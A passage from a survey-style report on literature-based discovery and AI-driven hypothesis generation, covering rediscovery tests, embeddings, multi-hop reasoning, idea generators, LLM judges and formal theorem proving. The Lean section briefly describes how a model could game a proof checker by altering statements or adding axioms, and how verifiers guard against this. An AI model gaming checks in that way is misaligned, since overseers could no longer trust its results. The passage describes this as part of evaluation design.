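Filtering can greatly shorten these lists, as *Seeking Informativeness in Literature Based Discovery* (Preiss, 2014) shows with a database of 68 million extracted statements. Without filters, the only middle terms between fish oil and Raynaud's were "patient" and "volunteer helper". By the field's usual standard this was a successful rediscovery, though both links were noise. The thesaurus had two codes for the disease, and merging such synonyms added four more middle terms, including blood viscosity, which Swanson had used. Removing 70 broad categories, such as geographic areas and languages, then eliminated the two useless terms. A third filter removed any concept that served as a middle term unusually often.

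For an open search starting from the hormone somatomedin C, a similar set of filters cut the candidates from 82,601 to 3,005. But filters also remove good links, such as the one Swanson and Smalheiser had found between estrogen and Alzheimer's disease. Preiss found 331 middle terms between the two before applying the third filter and none afterward, because estrogen is itself such a common middle term that the filter had deleted it. Preiss recovered the link with a less strict rule, which cuts a connection only when both of its concepts have very many connections.

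Developers disagree on whether a well-connected concept makes a good bridge. The tool that produced the melatonin chain ranks a chain higher if its concepts have many connections, on the theory that such concepts are important. Preiss treats the same property as a sign that a concept is too general to be useful.

### Testing a program on the past

For much of the field's history, developers tested a new program by checking whether it could reproduce Swanson's discoveries. This test is weak because there are only a few discoveries to reproduce, and a program that finds all of them may also return thousands of bad candidates. Hindsight can also bias the test. When Lindsay and Gordon reproduced the magnesium case, they removed some highly ranked middle terms because they knew these would not lead to magnesium. Arrowsmith's list of words to ignore, which eventually grew to 9,500, was criticized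 as fitting the fish oil case too closely.

Swanson also narrowed his search by starting from diseases he knew from experience. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, a Substack essay, he had Raynaud's syndrome and often suffered from migraines. In 2006 he proposed that endurance athletes run a higher risk of atrial fibrillation, and he was a keen runner who had that condition too. A program that has to choose from thousands of diseases faces a much harder search.

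Time-slicing is a better test. The researcher runs the program on papers published before a cutoff date and counts how many of the predicted links appear in later papers. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt did the first systematic comparison of this kind in 2009, using Medline, the main index of medical papers. They counted a link as real if the two terms appeared together in any document after the cutoff. Aamot reports that 8.8% of the most precise method's candidates later appeared, and that it found 54% of all the links that appeared. This method borrows a technique for finding products that shoppers buy together. The method that found the most links found 88% of them, and 2.29% of its candidates later appeared.

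These figures roughly show how the hit rate falls as a search widens. For every 1,000 links that later appeared, the first method found about 538 in a list of 6,100 candidates, and the second found 880 in a list of 38,400. The second list has 32,300 more candidates and 342 more hits, or about one extra hit for every 95 extra candidates.

I wouldn't read 8.8% as the share of candidates that were true, because the check makes errors in both directions. Two terms can appear in the same abstract without anyone having discovered anything. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), a post by a company that makes AI research tools, gives the example of "diabetes" and "blood sugar". A true link that nobody has tested yet, meanwhile, counts as a miss. It is also hard to be sure that nobody had made a discovery before the cutoff.

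Time-slicing rewards safe predictions. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, four practitioners writing for the OECD, note that if dexamethasone helps COVID-19 patients, similar steroids may help them too. Such a prediction is likely to come true and would probably score well, but scientists in the field would find it obvious. Other things being equal, a hypothesis is less likely to be true the further it departs from current knowledge.

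Tests of whether these searches can predict new findings are rarer. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by the field's main groups, and experimenters have confirmed some of them. The field's practitioners did most of these analyses themselves, and few working biomedical scientists use the tools. The best-known success came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the company BenevolentAI used graphs built from the literature to screen 378 drugs in two days, cut the list to six, and chose baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Patients given it in a trial recovered faster and fewer died, and US regulators authorised the drug for emergency use in November 2020. We can't estimate from this one search how often similar searches succeed.

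### Thermoelectric materials

In materials science, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) used a method that needed no explicit middle term. For *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, they collected 3.3 million abstracts and trained an algorithm called Word2vec on the 1.5 million about inorganic materials. It represented each word, including chemical formulas, as a list of 200 numbers called an embedding, and gave similar embeddings to words that appeared in similar contexts. The researchers could therefore rank materials by how close they were to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity, and look for high-ranking ones that no abstract had described as thermoelectric.

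The principle is still close to Swanson's. The compound CsAgGa2Se4 ranked high because it lay near words such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which lie near "thermoelectric". *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that Word2vec approximates a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than expected by chance, so it is a refined form of co-occurrence counting.

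Tshitoyan and colleagues first checked the ranking against physics calculations. Among the 7,663 candidates with such calculations, the ten ranked highest had an average power factor (a component of thermoelectric quality) 3.6 times that of all candidates and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the embeddings' ranking had a 59% rank correlation with measured power factor, compared with 31% for the calculations.

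They then ran a time-sliced test, training the model on abstracts from before each of 18 cutoff years between 2001 and 2018 and taking its top 50 predictions each time. Within five years of the cutoff, these materials were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in an abstract with a thermoelectric keyword. They were three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, a property that most thermoelectrics need. So considering only materials with a band gap would by itself have multiplied the hit rate by about 2.7.

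By 2019, researchers had studied three of the top five predictions from the 2009 run, including CuGaTe2, which became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Nobody had studied the other two, HgZnTe and SmInO3, which contain toxic or expensive elements. Both count as misses in the test, although they may be good thermoelectrics.

Adding more training text didn't always help. Tshitoyan and colleagues improved their model by removing abstracts unrelated to inorganic materials, and a model trained on Wikipedia, with about ten times as much text, did much worse on materials questions.

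A later dataset shows how much this kind of search leaves out. In *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026) counted 3,720 materials that papers first linked with thermoelectricity between 2001 and 2018. Only 828 of them (22%) were among the candidates taken from papers published from 1996 to 2000. A program that ranks materials named in those earlier papers could not have proposed the other 78%, however much computation it used. Some of the other materials may appear in papers from before 1996, and a chemist might have guessed others by swapping one element for another in a known formula, so they are not all cases of missing facts.

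### Predicting what scientists will try

A person has to notice a link, and it may help to know who is in a position to do so. Sourati and Evans (2023) included this information in the model they describe in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*. Their network connects every paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. A program takes random walks through the network, starting from a property such as thermoelectricity, then moving to a paper that mentions it, to an author or material in that paper, to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on. It deletes the authors from each walk and trains an embedding on the rest. A material ends up close to a property if a short chain of people connects them, for instance because someone who studies the property once worked on the material.

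Sourati and Evans set the cutoff at 2001 and took their model's top 50 predictions for each of three electrochemical properties from a pool of about 100,000 compounds. On average, these predictions were about twice as precise as those of a text-only model like Tshitoyan's. For drugs and 100 human diseases, checked against a curated database, precision was 43% higher. Part of the gain didn't depend on information about authors, because a version of the model whose walks through the literature skipped them also beat the text-only model substantially. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in abstracts had misled the text-only model.

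Their most striking results concern COVID-19. Of the 50 drugs that the author-aware model ranked highest using papers from before 2020, 38% had entered a COVID-19 trial by the end of 2020, and 42% by July 2021. For the text-only model, the figures were 10% and 12%. When Wu and colleagues reran this test, they found that 279 of the 3,118 drugs in the pool entered trials, so about 9% of drugs picked at random would have done so. The text-only model was therefore hardly better than chance, so the fourfold improvement over it is less impressive than it sounds, but 42% is still almost five times the random rate.

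A prediction here counts as correct if somebody started a trial of the drug, which shows only that researchers thought it worth testing. The model is good at predicting what scientists will try next, as Sourati and Evans say. It also ranked authors by how likely they were to find new thermoelectric materials, and 40% of the top 50 did so within a year. The more the experts on a property overlapped with the experts on a material, the sooner somebody published the link between the two.

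Discoveries that nobody is well placed to make are more interesting for this report's question, but later papers can't be used to check predictions of them. Sourati and Evans reversed the model to look for "alien" hypotheses, which the text makes plausible but which are far from any scientist's expertise. As they put more weight on distance from experts, fewer of the predictions appeared in later papers, and those that did took longer to appear. For COVID-19, researchers tried none of the predictions once that weight passed 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

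To judge the rest, they used scores from physics calculations or databases of protein interactions, which were available for about 45% of the properties. Those scores held up until the weight reached about 0.4, well after the share of predictions that scientists published had collapsed, and for some properties they rose above the average for published discoveries. If the scores are right, scientists miss some good combinations because the right person isn't there to see them. But no laboratory tested these predictions, and a score calculated from known theory is a weaker check than an experiment.

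More computation doesn't reliably improve this kind of model. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on up to 2.5 million walks, in steps of 5,000. With more walks, the rankings sometimes improved, sometimes levelled off and sometimes got worse. The best stopping point usually became clear only once the later discoveries were known. The extra walks go over the same papers again, so these results don't show whether trying more candidates would help.

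Wu and colleagues' remedy is to rank the candidates a second time by closeness to known examples, such as the materials already known to be thermoelectric in 2000, and to stop at the smallest number of walks where the two rankings agree almost as much as they ever do. This came within 1.9 percentage points, on average, of the best choice made in hindsight. In all six settings they tried, they also found more later discoveries by moving candidates up the list when both rankings favoured them.

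### A background plus inspirations

Language models can propose a whole hypothesis in words, whereas older programs proposed a pair of terms. The MOOSE systems make the search over combinations explicit. Their developers assume that most hypotheses combine a research background, b, with a few "inspirations", i₁ to iₖ, which are published pieces of knowledge that nobody has yet connected to that background. An and Yang (2026), in *MOOSE-Copilot*, write this as h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ), where h is the hypothesis. Each inspiration requires two steps, which are picking the right paper given the draft so far and then combining that paper with the draft to produce the right next draft. The chance of reaching h is roughly the product of the chances of success at each step.

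The model reads titles and abstracts, picks promising papers, writes a draft hypothesis with each, and then searches again using the draft. It keeps only the drafts that score highest. In one experiment, *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), the chemistry version, kept the top 4% of a 300-paper collection, or 12 papers. If a hypothesis needs two inspirations from those 300 papers, there are 44,850 possible pairs, but a search that keeps 12 papers and goes through the collection again for each makes only 3,900 judgements. The saving depends on the first inspiration looking promising before the second is found. *MOOSE-Chem* also criticises earlier systems for retrieving papers that are close to the background in meaning or citations, since these are often too close to inspire anything.

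An and Yang tested the newer system on 51 published papers. They gave it each paper's research question and a survey of the field, then measured what share of the published hypothesis's elements it recovered. The system recovered 11.4% on its own and 15.4% with a starting hint. An earlier MOOSE system that refines a hypothesis in detail recovered 10.3%.

An and Yang then combined exploration with refinement and compared two ways of choosing which draft to refine. When the system chose by its own scores, it recovered 12.7%. When a language model that had seen the answer chose, recovery rose to 18.3%. The drafts came from the same kind of search in both cases, so the difference suggests that the system often had a better draft available and failed to identify it. With four rounds of strong feedback from the model that had seen the answer, recovery reached 27%, and the search took 90 steps on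 average, against 479 for unaided refinement. A real scientist doesn't know the answer in advance, so An and Yang treat these figures as an upper bound on what guidance can do.

These percentages measure how much of one particular published idea the system reproduced, so they aren't hit rates. A different hypothesis that would also have worked gets little or no credit. The 51 papers also contain no failed hypotheses, because each hypothesis passed its tests before it was published.

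### Answers the model may have read

Rediscovery tests can also be contaminated by training data that postdates the test's cutoff. Tshitoyan and colleagues could train 18 small models on abstracts from before a given year because small models take little compute to train. Few academic groups can afford to do that with a large language model, so most use one already trained on much of the later literature. Elicit calls this look-ahead bias and says there is no reliable way to remove such knowledge from a trained model.

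Testing a model only on discoveries made after its training ended reduces the risk that it has already seen the answers, but doesn't eliminate it. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, assembled 110 publicly posed mathematical questions that were solved in 2026. For 55 of them, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. A model from the same family as the system that found a solution may in effect have seen the answer, so Yao and colleagues excluded such questions for each model separately.

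Seven AI agents attempted 40 of the solved questions under a fixed budget, and a solution counted only if two independent checkers accepted the proof in Lean. Without access to outside sources, the agents each solved between zero and seven, mostly the same three questions with short solutions. With the live web, the best agent solved 27, nearly always after downloading the published solution. The agents scored low without the web partly because they often gave up on hard problems before their time ran out. But the gap between seven and 27 shows how much a rediscovery test can overstate a system's ability to make discoveries if the system can look up the answers.

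Another way to avoid contamination is to invent the facts. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces 15 artificial datasets, each with up to ten million rows, in which the researchers planted 351 causal relationships. An AI agent explores the data and proposes hypotheses, and the researchers test each one by changing the relevant variables in the hidden model that generated the data. A correct hypothesis gets credit even if it isn't one of the planted relationships. The best system had a precision of 47% and found 51% of the planted relationships. These figures include the system's failures and don't depend on what scientists happened to study. But the agent could check its ideas against the data before proposing them, so I expect a search of papers alone to do worse.

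### Unusual combinations and citations

Other researchers have used published papers to test whether work that makes unusual combinations is cited more. In 2013, Uzzi and colleagues analysed 17.9 million papers, using the journals each paper cited to identify the areas it combined. Papers that added an unusual pairing to otherwise conventional work were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited. Shi and Evans (2023) built a model to predict which keywords and cited journals would occur together in tens of millions of papers and patents. They found that work with surprising combinations was more likely to be in the top 10% by citations. This happened most often when scientists from one field published in a distant one.

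These studies include only the attempts that led to a publication, so they don't show that researchers should try more unusual combinations. Suppose that researchers try 1,000 unusual combinations, publish 20 and get two highly cited papers. They also try 1,000 conventional ones, publish 200 and get ten. The unusual combinations then have a higher success rate among published papers (10% against 5%) but a lower one among all attempts (0.2% against 1%). Citations are also a doubtful check, since they measure attention, which a surprising paper may attract whether or not it is right.

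Lee Fleming's 2001 study of patents comes a little closer to counting failures, because inventors patent many things that nobody later uses. He found that new combinations of technologies led on average to less useful inventions, judged by how often later patents cited them. Their usefulness also varied more, so they produced more failures and more breakthroughs. The study still leaves out ideas that inventors dropped before filing a patent.

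## Whether language models combine the facts they hold

A program like Arrowsmith can go through the papers in its database one by one. A language model stores the facts it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and has no list of them to go through. It recalls them in response to cues in the text it is processing. A prompt about Raynaud's syndrome will probably bring up the finding that patients have viscous blood, because papers on Raynaud's report it. The same prompt is much less likely to bring up a paper on fish oil that never mentions the disease. To reach that paper, the model has to do a second lookup, with viscous blood as the cue.

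To make discoveries by combining known facts, a model must be able to join two facts when asked, choose which facts to join without being told, and recognise when the result matters. Patel asked why models that had memorised so much had discovered so little. That question involves all three abilities, but researchers have mostly tested them separately.

### Joining two facts on request

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. Suppose someone asks who is married to the performer of "Imagine" and wants an immediate answer. One layer has to retrieve John Lennon so that a later layer can use his name to retrieve Yoko Ono. If the first fact is stored in the 20th layer and the second in the 10th, the model retrieves Lennon's name too late to look up his wife. Written reasoning,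 often called chain of thought, avoids this problem because once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text and the next pass through the layers can start from it.

It is hard to test whether a model can combine real facts without writing out the intermediate step, because the answer may have been in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" often enough to guess the answer. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

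In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on these facts (trained them further on a small data set), including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, a small open model. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question that combined the two facts, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in, along with its answer. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts in training and were tested on the combined question. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than guessing.

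The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first fact of each chain into the early layers of Llama 3 and the second into later ones, and the model still failed to combine them. They suspect that a model learns "Hay" in two unconnected forms, as an answer to produce and as a cue for looking up other facts, and can't use the answer as a cue.

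The small Llama model could answer some combined questions immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It also had some success when one of the facts was real. For example, after learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language without an intermediate step. Across 17 such data sets, it answered about 20% of combined questions correctly, while it knew the real fact about 65% of the time.

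These results have mixed implications for literature-based discovery. Swanson's two facts came from papers that did not cite each other, which resembles the case where the models failed. But both facts were real, and models may store facts from their original training in a more usable form than facts from fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference.

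Training can teach a model to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but longer chains of facts require far more training. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". About 20,000 practice questions were enough for the models to answer new two-step questions. Three-step questions required ten times as many, and four-step questions a hundred times as many. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough for four steps too. The models therefore needed more training mainly because of the number of possible sequences of relations, which is 160,000 per person for four steps, rather than the number of facts in each chain.

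Larger and newer models are better at combining real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and required them to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Two-step questions right | Three-step questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
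| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from runs in which the question was followed by the numbers 1 to 300. This filler adds no information but gives the model more positions at which to compute, and it raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, although it is newer. Gemini's scores could be too high because Greenblatt couldn't switch its reasoning off. He counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, but the model may sometimes have reasoned without the service he used passing that reasoning on. Still, the trend has continued, and GPT-6 Astra, a later model, can answer some questions with four or five steps.

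In another test, Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt, so that Opus 4.5 only had to follow the chain from one table to the next. When the prompt repeated the material, the model got every two-step and three-step question right. This suggests that most of the difficulty lies in recalling facts at the right moment rather than in connecting them.

Written reasoning has improved much faster than silent reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing (*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer this way has doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the uncertainty is wide, with a doubling time between 167 and 691 days. With written reasoning,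 the length of software task that models can complete has doubled about every six months.

A current model that can write out its steps rarely has trouble joining two facts it knows when a question names both links. But as *LLM Daydreaming* points out, a deployed model's weights are frozen, so a connection it works out in one conversation is gone in the next unless someone saves it.

### Joining facts during training

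Models can also combine information while they are learning it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements that gave the distance from "City 50337" to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, but never its name. The model could then often say that City 50337 was Paris, which country it was in and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models worked out the bias of a coin from single flips, and the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning worked better than putting up to 200 of the statements in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both were unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the functions.

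Other researchers have seen models make the same kind of inference about the reliability of sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes their finding that models absorb more from a source if later training examples agree with what it reported, and less if they contradict it.

Models can identify Paris from thousands of hints but can't combine two facts about Russ and Hay, probably because training rewards only the first inference. Working out where the city is makes distances easier to predict, but connecting Russ to Hay's birthplace doesn't make it easier to learn whom he married. The same would be true of most undiscovered connections. For example, knowing that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's would hardly help a model predict the next word of a paper on either subject.

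### Choosing which facts to join

The two-step questions above all specify which two facts to look up. For example, a question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse requires finding out who the spouse is and then where that person was born. A researcher who wants a treatment for Raynaud's knows the disease but not which facts connect it to a treatment, and a day-dreaming loop starts with neither a problem nor a solution.

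Several people have tried to build such loops. In an early attempt with GPT-3, Smus wrote a script that picked two random notes from a personal collection and asked the model for a connection between them. The results were often nonsensical and sometimes funny.

Sean Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, argued that models might produce new ideas if software around them got them to bring up the right combination of things they already know. He then built a prototype called "idea mill", which he described in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*. The five models he tried, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, produced vague links. Given fungal networks and touch screens, for instance, a model might suggest a touch screen that uses the networked nature of fungi, without explaining how it would work. Goedecke got better results by supplying only mechanisms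 and by giving the models a specific problem.

He also had trouble getting varied facts out of the models. When he asked repeatedly for a concrete fact, he got the same small set, and he found no prompt that would reliably produce a random one. In the end he asked Claude Opus for twenty facts about one discipline after another and pasted the answers into a file. He also tried filling the prompt with poetry and unrelated facts to imitate a wandering mind, but this made no noticeable difference. The system produced "a few genuinely novel ideas" that seemed promising to him, but he doesn't report how many ideas it generated in total.

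The other loops don't provide a hit rate either. zby, in *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, tested whether models released before mid-2025 could reinvent Gwern's proposal from a supplied set of concepts. Some did, according to the five essays published from the highest scorers. But a person who knew the answer chose the concepts, and an unprompted search would have to choose them itself. *Daydream // Residue* (2026) is a blog written by a scheduled loop that samples notes, feeds and its own earlier output, and a separate evaluator decides what to keep. It published 18 short pieces in ten days in May 2026, and according to its description of the method, "most runs produce nothing".

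Controlled tests show the same lack of variety that Goedecke noticed. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, collected 150 solutions to each of a set of research problems from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The 150 solutions came from only seven or eight fields. Asking the models to look in other fields barely helped.

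A different prompt did help. It asked the model to list the objects in a problem and the relations between them, find a problem elsewhere with the same structure, and search for solutions there. For example, an implant that releases a cancer drug into tissue resembles an underground tank leaking into groundwater, so a program for modelling contaminated groundwater might help predict where the drug goes. This method used two model calls per solution, as did simply asking for solutions from other fields, but it produced nearly 3.5 times as many distinct fields. A model that compared the solutions with the literature judged 50% to 69% of the analogical ones novel, compared with 22% to 38% for the request for other fields and 2% to 9% for a plain request. People shown one analogical solution and one from the request for other fields chose the analogical one as more novel 78% of the time, and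 considered 67% of the analogical solutions reasonable.

Choosing well among fields is different from recalling more of them. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring ideas. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the whole list, which removed the need for recall, and asked for 300 promising combinations of three ideas out of about 3.35 million possible ones.

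Artiles and colleagues then ranked all 3.35 million combinations with two small models of their own. One scored how plausibly three ideas belonged in the same paper, and the other scored how likely any existing group of authors was to propose them. The top 300 were more varied than either large model's choices, even when the large models could see everything they had picked so far. In blind ratings, experts scored the resulting ideas about as highly as those of the best large model.

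They also trained the two scoring models only on papers from before 2025 and checked which combinations appeared in 2025. When they kept less than 1% of the candidates, they recovered those combinations at 35.9 times the chance rate. For strictly novel combinations, the rate was 3.24 times chance, even after they gave extra weight to ideas far from existing authors. So the ranking helps much less when a discovery would be new. They also checked only whether somebody had published a combination, not whether it worked.

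Using several large models doesn't solve the lack of variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that ideas from different models stay similar even when prompts make individual ideas more novel, and that they lean heavily towards digital technology. Models may be capable of more variety, but it is hard to get it from them. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which uses about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, reports that common requests got repetitive poems, while the variety for especially unusual requests approached that of human poets. Variety is easier to achieve in poetry than in science, however, because poems don't have to be true.

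### Recognising a good idea

A day-dreaming loop also needs a critic, and language models tend to be too generous in that role. In the tests for *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models received a research idea, the related papers and a scoring guide. They rarely rated an idea "not novel", and tended to credit ideas with some novelty even when they had none. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares model judgements with 25,139 expert ratings. Experts gave weak ideas low scores, but the models' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale.

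When judging ideas, models may also be biased towards the kind that models write. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared model-written research questions with questions pursued in real papers. Model judges rated the model-written questions as highly novel, and favoured them even more strongly in direct comparisons. Human experts preferred the questions from real papers, and many of the model-written ones were narrow or stayed close to their source.

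*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) used six different models as judges of novelty and also varied the prompt, the amount of reasoning, access to related papers and the format of the ideas. The verdicts were highly unstable across these setups, so a developer who tries only one can't tell how much of a system's novelty score comes from the ideas rather than the setup.

The newest models may be better at judging ideas. In a test for *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 ideas without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, about the same as the 0.57 between the experts. The correlation for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, was 0.43. Astra agreed less with the experts on whether an idea was sound, which was also where the experts agreed least with each other.

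These results are compatible, because a correlation measures whether two judges put ideas in a similar order, and a judge that never gives low marks can still get the order roughly right. Such a judge is useful for ranking a batch of ideas, as some AI co-scientist systems do with tournaments, but much less useful for deciding whether any of them deserves a test, because nearly everything passes. A correlation of 0.57 with the experts is also only moderate agreement, so it doesn't show that a model can pick the ideas that would survive an experiment.

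### What better prompting could fix

Poor recall is a likely cause of missed connections, because the same models with the same number of calls reached more than three times as many fields when the prompt gave them better cues. It can't be the only cause, since Claude and Gemini chose less varied combinations than two small scoring models did, even when given the full list of ideas. More varied recall helps only if the additional candidates are good. Shen and colleagues implemented analogical solutions to four biomedical problems and got improvements on all four, including a nearly 13-fold gain on one measure of predicting how cells respond to a disturbance. Without a count of failures, these four successes don't establish a success rate. Implementing a random sample of the solutions from each kind of prompt and scoring them against existing methods would show whether reaching more fields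 produces more successful solutions.

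## Theorem proving under fixed budgets

For most of the searches described so far, researchers reported the successes but not the number of failures. Failures can be counted in formal mathematics, where researchers give an AI system a list of precisely stated problems and a fixed budget for each, and the system either finds a proof that a checker accepts or fails. A proof is also a clear example of combining known facts, since it is built from lemmas that people have already proved.

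### What the checker guarantees

Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. A model with access to a computer could still cheat, for example by changing the statement, redefining a term in it or adding the desired result as an axiom. The programs SafeVerify and Comparator guard against this by compiling the original statement separately, confirming that the submission proves exactly that statement using only Lean's three standard axioms, and running the proof through the kernel again.

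SafeVerify and Comparator nearly always agree. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, ran both on one model's attempts at 492 conjectures. SafeVerify accepted solutions to 147 of them, and Comparator accepted solutions to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five of the 147, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two others that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

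Mistakes in the statements cause more trouble. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that the kernel can't detect them. In 2016 Neil Sloane conjectured that a sequence of numbers matches another sequence in a figure of a published paper. The Lean version in *OEIS Open* defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, so a model "proved" the conjecture for $3. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe a proving system from Meta that found a short disproof of a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of spaces, because the Lean statement was missing a condition. A person therefore still has to read the statements.

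### Choosing lemmas from a library

Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics for Lean, contains more than 200,000 theorems. There are about 1.3 × 10^15 ways to choose three of them. A computer that tested a million of these sets per second would need 42 years to test them all. This understates the problem, because a proof also has to apply its lemmas in the right order and to the right objects. The longest proof that Meta's system completed was 7,124 lines long.

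No prover tries every combination of lemmas. One way to avoid doing so is to first select the lemmas that look relevant. Sledgehammer, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, selects facts from the library, passes them to automatic provers, and tries to rebuild in Isabelle any proof they find. A shortlist of 100 lemmas has only 161,700 sets of three, about eight billion times fewer than the whole library has. As with the filters on medical literature, the shortlist also rules out every proof that needs a lemma outside it.

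The automatic provers behind such tools date back to 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theory Machine, which used rules of thumb to look for proofs in symbolic logic. In 1965, John Alan Robinson introduced resolution, a single rule of inference. A search using it will eventually prove any valid statement in first-order logic but may run forever on an invalid one. Later programs became much better at discarding redundant steps, but people still wrote the rules that guided their searches.

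Learned models replaced some of those rules. In 2020, GPT-f used a language model to propose steps in the proof language Metamath, and the maintainers of Metamath's main library accepted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from its own successes and failures, with a search through possible Lean steps. Experts translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into formal languages for AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised geometry program. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal.

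General-purpose models have since overtaken these specialised provers, often at a very low price. AlphaProof solved 50 of 100 research problems with known solutions. Meta's system matched that score using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, on a budget of less than $0.30 per problem. In *EUREKA*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the same model to prove 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates, at a cost of $0.17 per problem, counting failed attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained specifically for proving, had solved 12.8% of these problems with up to 184 attempts at each. Solutions to most Putnam problems have been public for years, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

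In *EUREKA*'s single-agent runs, the model's text generation took 86% of the time and calls to Lean about 9%. Testing a candidate takes little time here, and the hard part is producing one worth testing.

Models still benefit from help with finding lemmas. Moalla and colleagues removed their system's tools for searching Mathlib, testing fragments of Lean and inspecting definitions, leaving only an editor that compiled the proof after each change. Its score fell from 69 to 49 on 100 Putnam problems and, with a stronger model, from 63 to 49 on 100 harder algebra problems. Restoring any one of the search tools recovered most of the loss, but so did restoring only the tool for testing fragments. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from quickly checking lemmas the model half remembers, rather than from finding lemmas new to it.

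### Conjectures at $50 each

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a database in which mathematicians record sequences of whole numbers and conjectures about them. A Google DeepMind team collected 2,649 of its open conjectures for *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). The team used Gemini to choose 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automatic proving, and a Gemini agent translated them into Lean. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 492.

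In August 2026, Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, tested general-purpose models on the same 492 conjectures. Each model had a command line, a text editor, a display of its remaining budget, Lean with Mathlib, and computer algebra software, but no internet. It could either prove or disprove each conjecture. With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%.

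Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it resolved, not counting failed attempts. If each of the 345 failed attempts used its full $50 budget, the run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture.

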